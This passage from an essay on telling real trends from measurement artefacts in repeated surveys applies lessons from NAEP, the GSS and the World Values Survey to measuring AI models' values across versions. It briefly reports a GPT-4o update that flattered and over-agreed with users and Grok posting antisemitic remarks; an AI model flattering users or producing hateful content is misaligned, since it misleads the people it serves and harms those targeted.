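Finding the cause was harder. The staff considered the sample, the statistical procedures, the types of question, and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a testing day and might have upset pupils. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They documented how the assessment had changed since 1984 but could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

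The Education Department had meanwhile appointed a panel of 15 experts under Edward Haertel, who later wrote the 2016 history of the fixed series. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) describes the panel's conclusions. The 1986 tests were given 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 tests, and pupils had to answer more background questions. The gap between strong and weak pupils had also widened, so most of the panel suspected that these changes in the test had mainly hurt weaker pupils.

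A false drop can also occur because the earlier wave's results were too high. The panel suggested that this may have happened in 1984. School reforms in 1983 had introduced stiffer graduation requirements, which may have led more weak pupils to drop out, raising the average among the 17-year-olds who remained.

One panel member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She argued that the declines were real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics in the early grades that may have harmed weaker 9-year-olds. The wider gap between strong and weak pupils fits her explanation as well as the majority's. Haertel replied that "changes in curriculum just don't happen that fast."

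Neither side could settle the matter with the data from 1984 and 1986. NAEP therefore calibrated the tests after the fact, giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils in 1988. Subtracting the difference between them from the original drop leaves the real change:

real change = (new test 1986 − old test 1984) − (new test 1988 − old test 1988)

In an invented example, the average score falls from 290 on the old test in 1984 to 278 on the new one in 1986. In 1988, similar groups of pupils average 290 on the old test and 280 on the new one. The new test therefore lowers scores by 10 points, so only 2 points of the 12-point drop between 1984 and 1986 are real. Like a splice, this calculation assumes that the effect was the same at both dates, here 1986 and 1988.

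Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that a new analysis found reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The apparent drop was probably caused mainly by presenting the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, says more cautiously that the order and context of the questions explained part of the drop.

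Chall was right that reading had declined, but the decline was much smaller than the first results suggested. The recovery also counts against her explanation, since a lasting change in how schools taught reading should have kept scores down. NAEP still left the 1986 figures out of its trend report because nobody fully understood them. The episode led it to recommend counting new items towards long-range trends only after two consecutive assessments.

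The case also shows a weakness in one of the original grounds for doubt, since a comparison group can look normal and still be affected. The first analysis showed 13-year-olds improving slightly, but the corrected one showed a slight decline. The changed test may have raised their scores a little while lowering those of the other two groups.

### Changes in the sample, the coding and the survey organisation

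A change in who gets asked can look like a change in the population. The GSS selects a set of areas from each new census and interviews people only in those areas. The 1972 survey used an older selection that included Utah. The selection based on the 1970 census left Utah out, so the surveys that followed had fewer Mormons. The next selection included Utah again, and the share of Mormons in the sample rose significantly. In the raw data, Mormonism therefore appears to decline after 1972 and recover in the 1980s.

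Changing which areas a survey samples can shift its results because each chosen area stands in for others like it. The General Social Survey (GSS) change log gives the example of Topeka, Kansas, which had 0.05% of the national population but would supply about 1% of the sample if selected. That does no harm if people in Topeka resemble people in Omaha, but it matters for groups that live mostly in one place. The selection based on the 1980 census, for example, included Mormons and Cajuns but missed Aleuts. Smith reports that the GSS ran old and new sampling designs side by side in 1975–76, 1983 and 1993 to measure the effects of such changes.

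Changing the list of models in a test can cause the same kind of break. Suppose five models endorse a statement 50% of the time on average, and researchers add a sixth, from another developer, that endorses it 80% of the time. The average rises to 55% although no model has changed. The topics are also a sample. A topic that makes up one in 2,000 real conversations but one in 20 test prompts has a hundred times its natural weight, so replacing it can noticeably move the average.

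The Detroit study showed that coding can produce a break even when the sample and the answers stay the same. If nobody can recode the old answers, merging categories sometimes helps. In the GSS item on how often people pray, the count of "never" depended on coding and on the printed answer codes, so the GSS suggests combining "never" with "less than once a week". A shift between those two categories then no longer affects the series, but the merged series also can't show whether people who seldom prayed have stopped altogether.

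In 1984, the codes for several religious items did not systematically distinguish "don't know" from a missing answer. A similar error occurs when a script that queries an AI model gives refusals and failed connections the same code. If the developer's servers are overloaded during one wave, the model will then seem to have become more reluctant to answer.

Breaks can also appear when a series combines data from several survey organisations, or "houses". Each trains its interviewers and handles awkward replies in its own way, and researchers call the resulting differences house effects. After the GSS and the Harris polling firm published different trends in confidence in the country's leaders, *In Search of House Effects* (Smith, 1978) compared answers to the same question from the GSS and from another organisation at nearly the same time. Of 33 comparisons less than five months apart, 10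 showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about two.

Smith did not conclude that the ten differences were house effects. Five of them came from a single comparison of questions about government spending, which the Roper organisation had asked in December 1973 and the GSS in March 1974. Roper had recorded more "don't know" answers on all ten spending items. Leaving out the "don't know" answers brought two of the five differences within sampling error.

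The largest difference stayed at 13 points, with fewer people telling Roper that the country spent too little on the environment. December 1973 was the height of the oil embargo, and energy was a leading domestic story on 15 days that month, compared with one day in March. People could see that protecting the environment might conflict with drilling and mining. Smith therefore attributed the difference to a real change in opinion between December and March.

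Another difference came from two questions that looked the same but named the candidates in a different order. When people said how they had voted in 1968, 6.5 percentage points fewer named Nixon in the GSS, which mentioned his opponent first, than in the University of Michigan's election study, which mentioned Nixon first.

House effects are also avoidable. When two organisations shared the fieldwork for a single study in 1954, and again in 1960, their results were very similar, probably because they had coordinated their procedures. Research groups that test AI models could coordinate by sharing their scripts. If a model agrees with a statement in 45% of replies, disagrees in 30% and declines to answer in 25%, a group that discards refusals will report 60% agreement, while a group that keeps them will report 45%. A series that took one wave from each group would show a false change of 15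 percentage points.

### The move from interviews to the web

The GSS moved mostly to the web during the pandemic, and about 88% of respondents answered there in 2021. In 2022 interviewers returned to people's homes, and the web share fell to 46%. If people answer differently on the web, these changes could create one break in the data in 2021 and another in 2022.

Volunteered answers posed a particular problem. An interviewer who asks whether most people can be trusted doesn't offer "it depends" but records it if the respondent says it. A web page has to either show that option to everybody or leave it out. *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys* (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned web respondents to one version or the other for 19 questions. The table gives two of the results. The columns that leave out uncommitted answers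 are recalculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Marijuana should be legal: all answers | Leaving out "no opinion" | Most people can be trusted: all answers | Leaving out "it depends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, interviewers | 59.0% | 63.4% | 33.9% | 35.5% |
| 2022, interviewers | 67.8% | 72.2% | 26.2% | 28.8% |
| 2021–22, web, extra option hidden | 74.6% | 74.7% | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| 2021–22, web, extra option shown | 61.7% | 74.8% | 17.6% | 28.2% |

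Counting all answers, including "no opinion", support for legal marijuana rose after 2018 by about 3, 9 or 16 points, depending on which version of the survey people took. Leaving out "no opinion" removes most of that disagreement. The two web versions then agree almost exactly, and all three comparisons show a rise of 9 to 11 points. The "no opinion" option drew supporters and opponents in proportion to their numbers, so excluding the people who chose it makes the series comparable again.

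The same repair does not work for the trust question. When web respondents were shown "it depends" as an option, 37.6% chose it, compared with 4.6% who volunteered it in 2018. The option attracted about half of the people who would otherwise have said that most people can be trusted, but less than a third of those who would have said that you can't be too careful. Excluding the "it depends" answers therefore still leaves the share who say most people can be trusted six points lower than on the version that never offered the option.

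It is unclear whether trust really fell after 2018. The web version without the extra option shows almost no change, while interviewers recorded a fall of nearly eight points. Only the two web versions had randomly assigned respondents, so the people who spoke to an interviewer in 2022 may have differed from those who answered online. Sparkman and colleagues advise caution when combining the versions.

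The experiment's 2021 web questionnaire mistakenly displayed "don't know" on one version of the questions about suicide, so the researchers had to leave out that year's answers. They also tested showing related questions together in a grid and found no differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Not every change to a web page affects the answers, but it was hard to predict which ones would.

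An AI model's refusals to answer test questions can resemble either "no opinion" or "it depends" answers in a survey. If a new version declines equally often whichever way it would have answered, leaving out the refusals preserves the trend. If it declines mainly where the old version would have agreed, leaving them out creates a false fall in agreement. A researcher can check by asking the same model snapshot the questions with and without an explicit option to decline, as the GSS did with its web respondents.

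### When attitudes seem to become more consistent

Artificial breaks can also affect the correlations between answers. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most Americans' opinions on different issues were only loosely connected. In *The Changing American Voter* (1976), Norman Nie, Sidney Verba and John Petrocik reported that the correlations between those opinions had risen sharply in 1964 and stayed high. They thought politics itself had become more ideological, starting with that year's contest between Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater.

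The national election studies had also changed many of their questions in 1964. Earlier surveys had mostly asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, whereas the new questions asked them to choose between two opposing positions. According to Smith, the wordings and response scales of many policy items changed between the 1950s and the 1970s, often twice, as ideas about the best format developed.

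Agree-or-disagree items can distort correlations because some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. Suppose that liberals and conservatives are equally common and that opinions on two issues correlate at 0.40. One issue comes as a liberal statement and the other as a conservative one. If a fifth of respondents agree with both regardless of content, they count as liberal on one issue and conservative on the other, and the correlation falls to 0.17. Replacing the statements with balanced choices could bring it back to 0.40 although nobody's opinions had become more consistent. (If both statements were liberal, the same habit would raise the correlation to 0.50.)

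John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus tested the effect of the format change in 1978 by giving the old questions to a random half of one sample and the new questions to the other half. The old questions produced weak correlations like those of the 1950s, and the new ones produced stronger correlations like those found after 1964. George Bishop and his colleagues also concluded that the change in format could explain much of the rise. Nie and James Rabjohn defended the original finding in 1979.

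The experiments make it hard to believe that the full rise was real, but they can't rule out that some of it was, because nobody can go back and ask voters in 1960 the questions used in 1964. The new format also coincided with the 1964 election, much as the GSS restored "should" to its marriage item in the same wave that it moved to the web.

The same error can affect measures of consistency in AI models. If an older version often picks the last option regardless of its content and a newer version doesn't, the newer one will seem to have more coherent views, even if both have the same preferences when they respond to content. Lowering the sampling temperature between waves can also make a model seem more coherent by reducing random variation in its answers. Researchers who claim that models' preferences become more coherent as the models improve therefore need to check the format as well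 as the scores.

### A procedure for checking a suspicious change

These cases suggest five checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Read the change log.** Look for everything that differed between the two waves, including the date, the sample and the software. This gives a list of suspects but not the size of their effects, and it misses errors that nobody noticed, such as the missing "should".

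2. **Compare items that share a format.** A change in the format or the coding tends to move many items together, whatever they are about. A real change usually follows the subject. Opinion on environmental spending differed by 13 points between Roper and the GSS, while the other nine spending items differed by an average of 2.1 in the same direction. Even if the survey organisations were responsible for all of that 2.1, about 11 points would remain for the environment alone.

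3. **Look at results that should not have moved.** NAEP used other subjects and other publishers' tests. A series on AI models can include factual questions with the same layout as its value questions. If a new version starts giving wrong answers to questions that it answers correctly in ordinary conversation, the layout or the parser is probably at fault.

4. **Grade the stored answers from both waves again with the same grader.** If the change disappears, the original grading caused it. If it survives, the answers themselves changed, although the prompt may have changed them.

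5. **Repeat the old procedure.** This gives the strongest evidence, since it measures the effect of the change directly. NAEP had to wait for its next round of testing, but a researcher with access to the old model snapshot can do it in a day.

A break can have more than one cause, so it is worth checking for others after finding the first. The GSS–Roper comparison contained a difference in "don't know" answers, a real change in opinion in response to the oil embargo, and possibly a seasonal effect, since people may feel less generous about public spending in December. An analyst who stopped at the "don't know" answers would have missed the change in opinion.

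The third check is weaker for models than for people. A survey researcher can be confident that the distribution of birth years won't change much between two waves, but retraining can change almost anything about a model, including its factual knowledge. An old snapshot of the model, tested in both waves, is a better control. If its results match and only the new version differs, the difference comes from the model rather than from how the survey was run.

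### Why speed is poor evidence for a model

Haertel's argument about the curriculum rests on a general presumption that large populations change slowly. In support of this, Rosenfeld found that GSS attitudes moved by an average of 0.34 points a year, and at that rate a five-point change would take nearly 15 years. Some topics moved faster, with 41 items on race averaging 0.51 points a year and six on gay rights averaging 1.07.

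Earlier studies also found that change was mostly slow. Davis (1986), in *What the GSS Tells Us About Social Change, 1972-1985*, examined 243 items and called change "pervasive, steady, and slow". Duchon (1981), in *An Evaluation of Trends in GSS Items*, found that items, including background characteristics, moved by an average of 0.65 points a year. Only ten items moved by more than two points a year, and three of those measured income, which rose with inflation. Smith ranks shocks such as wars and political scandals second among the causes of social change, behind generational replacement.

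These averages make opinion look more stable than it is, because Rosenfeld's figures compare only the beginning and end of each series. An item that rose by ten points and then fell by ten would count as unchanged. During the oil embargo, opinion on a single issue moved by 13 points and back again within months. A jump in a human series should prompt an investigation, but it isn't proof of an error.

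Between versions of an AI model, researchers can't presume that a large jump in survey answers is a measurement error, as they might with people. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a survey of people a real ten-point change happens to one item in 500 between two waves, while a measurement error of that size affects one in 100. A ten-point jump is then five times as likely to be an error as a real change in opinion. Now suppose that retraining a model moves one item in five by ten points, and that measurement errors of that size are also more common, affecting one in 20. A jump is then four times as likely to be real. Researchers can infer very little from the size of a jump until someone has measured how often real changes and measurement errors of that size occur.

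The presumption that a break is artificial is much stronger for a fixed snapshot of a model. As long as the snapshot's name still refers to the same weights, any shift beyond random variation, however small, must come from something other than a change in the weights.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

A dispute over early versions of ChatGPT shows how these checks work. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in July 2023, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its most striking result was that GPT-4's accuracy in answering whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that the model had got worse.

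Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". When they tried numbers that weren't prime, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". In their view, the model's default guess had changed, but its ability had not.

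Chen and his colleagues then revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, but that was a drop of 33 points rather than the apparent 95 on the original test. The researchers attributed the drop partly to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. The two groups' results are not fully consistent, since a model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on the balanced test, not 84%.

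The other disputed result involved computer code. The original test ran each reply exactly as written, and the share of GPT-4's programs that passed fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the reply fail as a program even if the code inside was correct. Chen and colleagues later removed this extra text and regraded the replies.

| How the replies were graded | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 | Change |
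|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as written | 52% | 10% | −42 points |
| After removing text around the code | 52% | 70% | +18 points |

The fourth check reversed the result. Each row matches what some users would have experienced. A user whose software ran the replies automatically would have seen it break, while someone copying code by hand would have found that more of it worked. The mistake was to read the first row as a measure of programming ability.

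Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and behaviour is less reassuring for studies of values. A model's default answer to a question about prime numbers may change while its mathematical ability stays the same, but its default answer to a question about abortion may be exactly what the researcher wants to measure. A values survey can still have the same flaw as the prime-number test. If "agree" is the liberal answer to every item, a growing tendency to agree will look like a move to the left. Making "agree" the conservative answer to half the items would expose this tendency, just as testing non-prime numbers exposed the change in the model's default answer.

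The revised study also included questions from opinion surveys. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and only 22.1% in June. A series that discarded refusals would have compared its opinions on nearly all the questions with its opinions on fewer than a quarter of them. The average could have moved a long way even if every opinion it still gave had stayed the same. A fair comparison would use only the questions that both versions answered, and would report the change in the refusal rate alongside.

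### Changes behind an unchanged name

The 2023 snapshots had dates, but three cases from 2025 show how answers can change while the name users see stays the same. Each case calls for a different diagnosis.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and users noticed that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. The change was real, because the model was different. A research group that tested the model on those days would have recorded a trait that was gone by the following week, and a group that tested once a month would probably have missed it.

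In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. The company blamed a change in code that supplied instructions to the chatbot. It said the change had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. For people who read the posts, Grok's behaviour had changed. A series based on the model's answers through the programming interface might have shown no change, so whether this counts as a real change depends on whether the series tracks the product or the model.

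The third case was purely a software fault. Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that separate bugs had made some of Claude's replies worse in August and early September. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a different length of conversation, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

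A fault like this could also distort a measurement of values. Suppose a snapshot normally endorses a statement 60% of the time, but only 30% of the time on faulty servers that handle 16% of requests. The overall rate falls to 55.2%. A group that sends 2,000 questions before the fault and 2,000 during it would see a drop of about three standard errors. With 200 questions each time, the drop would be less than one standard error and would look like ordinary variation.

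Repeating a few frozen questions every day would help the group date such a fault, but only if there are enough answers to detect it. Spreading each wave over two weeks limits the damage, because a one-day fault then affects only a fourteenth of the answers. Since each answer has a time stamp, the group can compare that day with the others and ask the affected questions again.

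## When the same question stops measuring the same thing

A survey team can keep its wording, question order and coding the same and still record a false trend if people come to understand the question differently. Smith wrote his Second Law for this situation: "When constant measures produce non-constant measurement, change the measure to measure change."

### How questions go out of date

Some questions stop measuring the same thing because their words change meaning. In 1954 the polling firm Gallup asked Americans which city had the "gayest night life", and San Francisco came fifth. It would presumably rank higher today, because "gay" then meant lively and now usually means homosexual. Events can also change how people understand a phrase. In the late 1940s, when pollsters asked whether the United States would fight "another war" within ten years, people thought of a conflict like the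 Second World War. After the Korean War broke out, it was no longer clear which kind of war respondents meant, so the pollsters changed the wording to "world war".

Other questions fail because the world changes. In 1937 Gallup asked whether people preferred to get national news from a newspaper or the radio. Those were the main news media then, but by the 1950s the question left out television. The original GSS item on crime spending referred to a "rising crime rate". By 2005 the rate had not risen in most of the previous fifteen years, and somebody who wanted more police could reasonably have objected to the premise.

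A question can also stop being useful when nearly everyone gives the same answer. As support for racial integration grew, answers to several GSS items became too lopsided to show differences between people. The survey team added newer items, in some cases asked both sets for a while to calibrate them, and then retired the old ones.

Smith thought such cases were uncommon. Of ten basic background questions in the GSS, six had not changed between 1972 and 2004. He also distinguished grounds for changing a question that are easy to verify, such as lopsided answers or a false premise, from a shift in the meaning of a word, which is much harder to establish. A team that wants to improve a question can always claim that the question's meaning has drifted, so the team should have to produce evidence.

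Outdated facts are a particular problem for AI models because a snapshot's built-in knowledge ends with its training data. Two versions with the same attitude to policing could answer the crime item differently because one had learned from reports of rising crime and the other from reports of falling crime. An old snapshot asked about "the president" in 2026 may answer about whoever held office in its training data. Researchers can reduce the problem by stating the relevant facts in the prompt, so that every version starts from the same premise. But phrases like "today's most capable AI systems" will still refer to different systems each year.

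### Changing a candidate's name during fieldwork

The GSS had to apply the Second Law within days in 2024. It was asking people whether they would probably vote for Donald Trump, Joe Biden or someone else, or would probably not vote. On 21 July, about halfway through data collection, Biden withdrew and endorsed Kamala Harris. The questionnaire still listed Biden until noon on 25 July, when the team replaced his name with hers (Schapiro, Sparkman and colleagues, 2026, *Adjusting the ANES Module in the 2024 General Social Survey Mid-Fielding*).

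| Answer | Before the change (1,642 people) | After the change (1,454 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 33.8% | 40.6% |
| Joe Biden, then Kamala Harris | 31.0% | 37.5% |
| Someone else | 17.1% | 5.3% |
| Probably not vote | 18.1% | 16.6% |

Keeping Biden's name would have strictly followed the First Law, but the item would no longer have measured the choice facing voters. The GSS published a separate variable for each wording and a combined one that records only "Democratic candidate" or "Republican candidate". The combined variable can continue into later elections, but it tracks support for each party's candidate and can't show how people felt about Biden or Harris.

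Trump's support rose by as much as the Democrat's, and his share of those choosing one of the two stayed at 52%, so the table is weak evidence that Harris's arrival won back people who had wanted neither Biden nor Trump. Schapiro and colleagues warn that the two columns can't show how intentions shifted after the withdrawal, because people who respond late in a survey differ from those who respond early, and opinion also moved within each period. They conclude that the change did no substantial harm to the data. The figures are compatible with that conclusion but can't establish it, because the wording, the candidate and the mix of respondents all changed together.

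### Measurement invariance

The condition that an item relates to the underlying value in the same way across groups or dates is called measurement invariance. William Meredith gave a formal definition in 1993, which *Position* (2025) applies to language models. If X is the answer, ξ the underlying value and g the group, then

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of answers. In words, two respondents with the same underlying value must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. The groups can be countries, survey years or versions of a model.

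Researchers usually test a simpler version of this condition. They assume that each item follows the equation

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The loading is how much the answer changes when the underlying value changes by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose underlying value is zero, so it reflects everything other than the value that makes a statement easy or hard to agree with. With several items for each value, researchers can estimate the loadings and intercepts separately in each group and check whether they match.

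| Level of invariance | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the value | Only the general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as the link between the value and age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Averages |

Relationships can be compared across groups even if the intercepts differ, because an intercept adds the same amount to everybody's answer in a group and leaves the differences between people unchanged. But unequal loadings distort relationships. If the loading is 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, a ten-point difference in the underlying value moves the answers by eight points in the first country and four in the second, so an equally strong link with age would look half as strong there.

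Average scores are comparable across versions only if both the loadings and the intercepts stay the same. In an invented example, a model's support for personal freedom is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and researchers measure it with three statements. Each has an intercept of 10 and a loading of 0.8, so the older version scores 50 on each. One statement says that people should be free to publish whatever they like. In the older version's training data, this idea is mostly about newspapers and books, but in the newer version's it is often about fake images of real people, and the statement's intercept falls by 15.

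| Statement | Older version | Newer version, one intercept lower | Newer version, real fall in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to move | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Freedom to worship | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Freedom to publish | 50 | 35 | 45 |
| Average | 50 | 45 | 45 |

The average falls by five points in both cases, but in the middle column the model's support for freedom is unchanged. We can detect the shift by looking at the items separately, because a real fall moves all three. Smith therefore recommends scales with several items for long-term trends. If only one item has shifted, the other two could continue the series. Under a common rule for surveys of people, a comparison is acceptable if at least half of the items work in the same way.

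However, this check would miss a five-point fall in all three intercepts, because the result would match the last column exactly and no analysis of these answers could tell the two cases apart. Using equal numbers of positively and negatively worded statements would help if the cause was a growing tendency to disagree with everything, but not if the word "freedom" had acquired worse associations.

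To run the test on people, researchers first fit the equations with separate loadings and intercepts for each group. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts as well. If either step makes the equations fit the data much worse, the groups differ in whatever that step made equal. The usual cut-offs for "much worse" are conventions based on simulations of two groups, and they may be too strict for surveys of dozens of countries.

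### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Political scientists compare countries using WVS indices that combine several items. One of the best known is Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, which covers support for personal autonomy, gender equality, free choice in matters such as divorce and abortion, and giving ordinary people a say. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested WVS value indices for invariance and found that they were not comparable across countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls an earlier attempt he made with Hermann Dülmer, in which the countries differed so much that the calculations never reached a solution.

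Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, also found that Welzel's index is not invariant across countries or broader cultural zones, and argued that it mixes several distinct values. But one part of the index, which he calls pro-choice values, passed a looser test that allows small differences in loadings and intercepts.

Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, the founder of the WVS, rejected the test itself. They argued that many WVS indices are formative, meaning that the items together make up the concept, as separate debts add up to a person's total debt. The standard test assumes that the concept is reflective, meaning that one underlying attitude produces all the answers, so the answers should correlate. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* gives a convincing example of a formative index. Some people think that religious authorities should interpret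 the laws in a democracy, and others that the army should take over from an incompetent government. Both beliefs are misunderstandings of democracy, but someone who holds one has no reason to hold the other. An index can count such misunderstandings even if the items barely correlate. The same article finds this argument much less persuasive for emancipative values, the index that Welzel and Inglehart were defending.

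*Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2015) mainly proposes judging an index by its links to outside variables. If countries that score high on emancipative values are also more democratic, as the theory predicts, the index must capture something real about those countries. Individual answers contain plenty of error, but much of it cancels out in a national average.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) used arithmetic in *Non-invariance?* to argue that a test based on correlations could indicate that items work differently in two countries when the countries differ only in their average opinion. Suppose that in one country half the people agree with each of two statements, and the same people agree with both. The correlation between the answers is then 1. In another country, 95% agree with one statement and 70% with the other. The correlation there can't exceed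 0.35, even if everyone who agrees with the less popular statement also agrees with the more popular one.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) answered each point in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They said Welzel's group had given too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative. They pointed out that statistical models designed for answers in ordered categories can handle averages near the end of a scale. They also objected that a correlation between an index and an outside variable is meaningful only if the index is comparable across countries. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) made a related objection in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel's group still argued that the arithmetic makes the standard tests inconclusive for very different societies.

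Each side is right about the limits of the other's evidence. Failing the test doesn't show that a comparison is wrong. On a three-item WVS measure of how people understand democracy, between 37% and 55% of 60 countries had intercepts that deviated significantly, depending on the item. Yet in simulations built on those estimates, a newer method that tolerates such differences produced country averages that correlated above 0.98 with the true values. The simulations assume that the estimated deviations are correct, so they show only that accurate comparison is possible despite a failed test. A strong link to democracy doesn't show that a country's average is right, because a biased index can still rank countries roughly correctly.

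Correlations with outside measures are even weaker evidence that scores can be compared over time. If a switch to web questionnaires adds five points to every country's score in the latest wave, every country's trend is wrong by five points, but the correlation between the index and democracy in that wave stays the same because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. If a clumsy translation adds eight points to one country's score in every wave, its trend is right even though its rank is wrong in each wave. Tests across countries therefore can't settle whether a trend is sound. That requires testing whether the question measures the same thing at different dates. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, note that researchers have often considered it unrealistic to establish invariance across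 many countries and dates at once.

The same caution applies to two questionnaires that researchers often give to AI models. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review from January 2026, advises against comparing average scores across cultures on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It finds partial support for such comparisons with the short Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. Earlier tests with European data, described in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, could separate only seven values and found equal loadings but unequal intercepts. Good results among people don't show that either questionnaire works the same way in two versions of a model.

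### What psychometric studies of models have found

Most of the available evidence compares models with people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews several such studies. Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to three models in 2023 and found that the items did not group into the five traits they measure in people. The models also tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which moved scores by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. A common measure of consistency between items still looked acceptable, so a researcher who checked only that measure would have missed the problem. Xie and colleagues (2025) found that major models refused nearly 30% of items on standard human scales, and that translating an item changed scores by 5–20%.

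A larger study by Meyer and colleagues, which *GYROval* (2026) summarises, covered 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Many questionnaires include reversed items, where agreement means less of a trait. People's scores on the ordinary items correlated negatively with their agreement with the reversed ones, as expected, at between −0.69 and −0.82. Among models the correlations were positive, between +0.61 and +0.81. Habits of responding, such as agreeing with everything, accounted for 81–90% of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's. On questionnaires like these, a difference between two versions of a model could easily reflect how readily each one agrees.

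The WVS dispute bears directly on *GYROval*, a test of models' cultural values based on Welzel's index. *GYROval* notes that the index lacks scalar invariance even among human populations and that Welzel rejects the requirement. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a test of models to meet a standard that the original survey doesn't, but it gives no reason to believe that the index works the same way in version 4 and version 5 of a model. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) says that test designers have to check whether a test works the same way across models, languages and settings.

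### Testing invariance between two versions

Researchers can't simply run the standard test on two model snapshots. The test estimates loadings from the way answers vary together among many respondents. People who favour freedom of speech also tend to favour freedom of worship, and the strength of that tendency shows how closely each item follows the underlying value. For two items with independent errors,

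covariance of the answers = loading₁ × loading₂ × variance of the underlying value

A single snapshot has one set of weights and, if the idea applies at all, one underlying value. The variance on the right of the equation is therefore zero, and answers collected in separate sessions will not vary together, whatever the loadings are. The average answers are not enough to determine the loadings either, because ten items give ten averages and the equation has 21 unknowns for each version (ten loadings, ten intercepts and the value itself). Researchers therefore have to create variation, and what they learn depends on its source.

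One approach is to run the whole questionnaire in a single session, repeat it many times with random sampling, and treat each session as a respondent. Libovický did this with his four small models and compared the correlations between their answers with those in human data. On his measure, the correlation patterns of different countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The Mistral model that had come closest to Americans' average answers was 1.62 away from their correlation pattern, and its answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than people's are. Such sessions differ only by chance and by what the model has already written. If it happens to give a religious answer early on, its later answers may be religious too. The correlations then reflect how consistent a version's answers are with its earlier ones. That consistency can change between versions even when the way the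 items relate to a value does not.

**Personas** produce more variation. The researcher tells the model to answer as a retired farmer, then as a young nurse, and so on. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares such synthetic respondents with a Lithuanian survey of working life. Its checks include an approximate invariance test, and it uses the agreement between separate parts of the human sample as the upper limit for how well a model could match people. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can stand in for people, but the personas vary the role and not the model's own values. If two versions of a model passed, it would show that they imitate people in the same way. The instructions may also have less effect than the researcher intends. Similarly, Saha and colleagues found that naming a different year often barely changed a model's predictions.

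Paraphrases vary the wording, so they help to estimate error, but they are of little use for loadings. Estimating loadings requires the covariance between items, which can only be calculated from paired answers, and nothing naturally pairs the third paraphrase of an item on speech with the third paraphrase of an item on worship. A researcher could pair paraphrases by a shared feature, such as a formal tone, but the answers may then vary together because of the tone.

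Using many models as respondents comes closest to the original logic, because their weights differ. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between them. The questionnaires were designed to measure many traits, so one broad tendency seems to affect scores on a large share of them. Fifty is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and models from the same developer are not independent. The method could test whether items work the same way in models from 2024 and models from 2026, but version 4 and version 5 of a model would each be only one respondent.

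Researchers with access to the weights could instead create respondents by fine-tuning thirty copies of each version to support freedom to different degrees. They could then check whether each item measures the intended differences equally well in both sets of copies. The fine-tuning would have to use material unlike the test items, or it would teach the copies the answers. Of these designs, only this one deliberately varies the value, although it tests altered copies and not the released models.

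Welzel and Inglehart prefer to judge a measure instead by how it correlates with outside variables, but this is also hard to do here. A natural outside variable is what a model does in longer tasks. But with only two versions of a model, any two measures that both change will correlate at exactly +1 or −1, so a group would need many versions before the correlation was informative.

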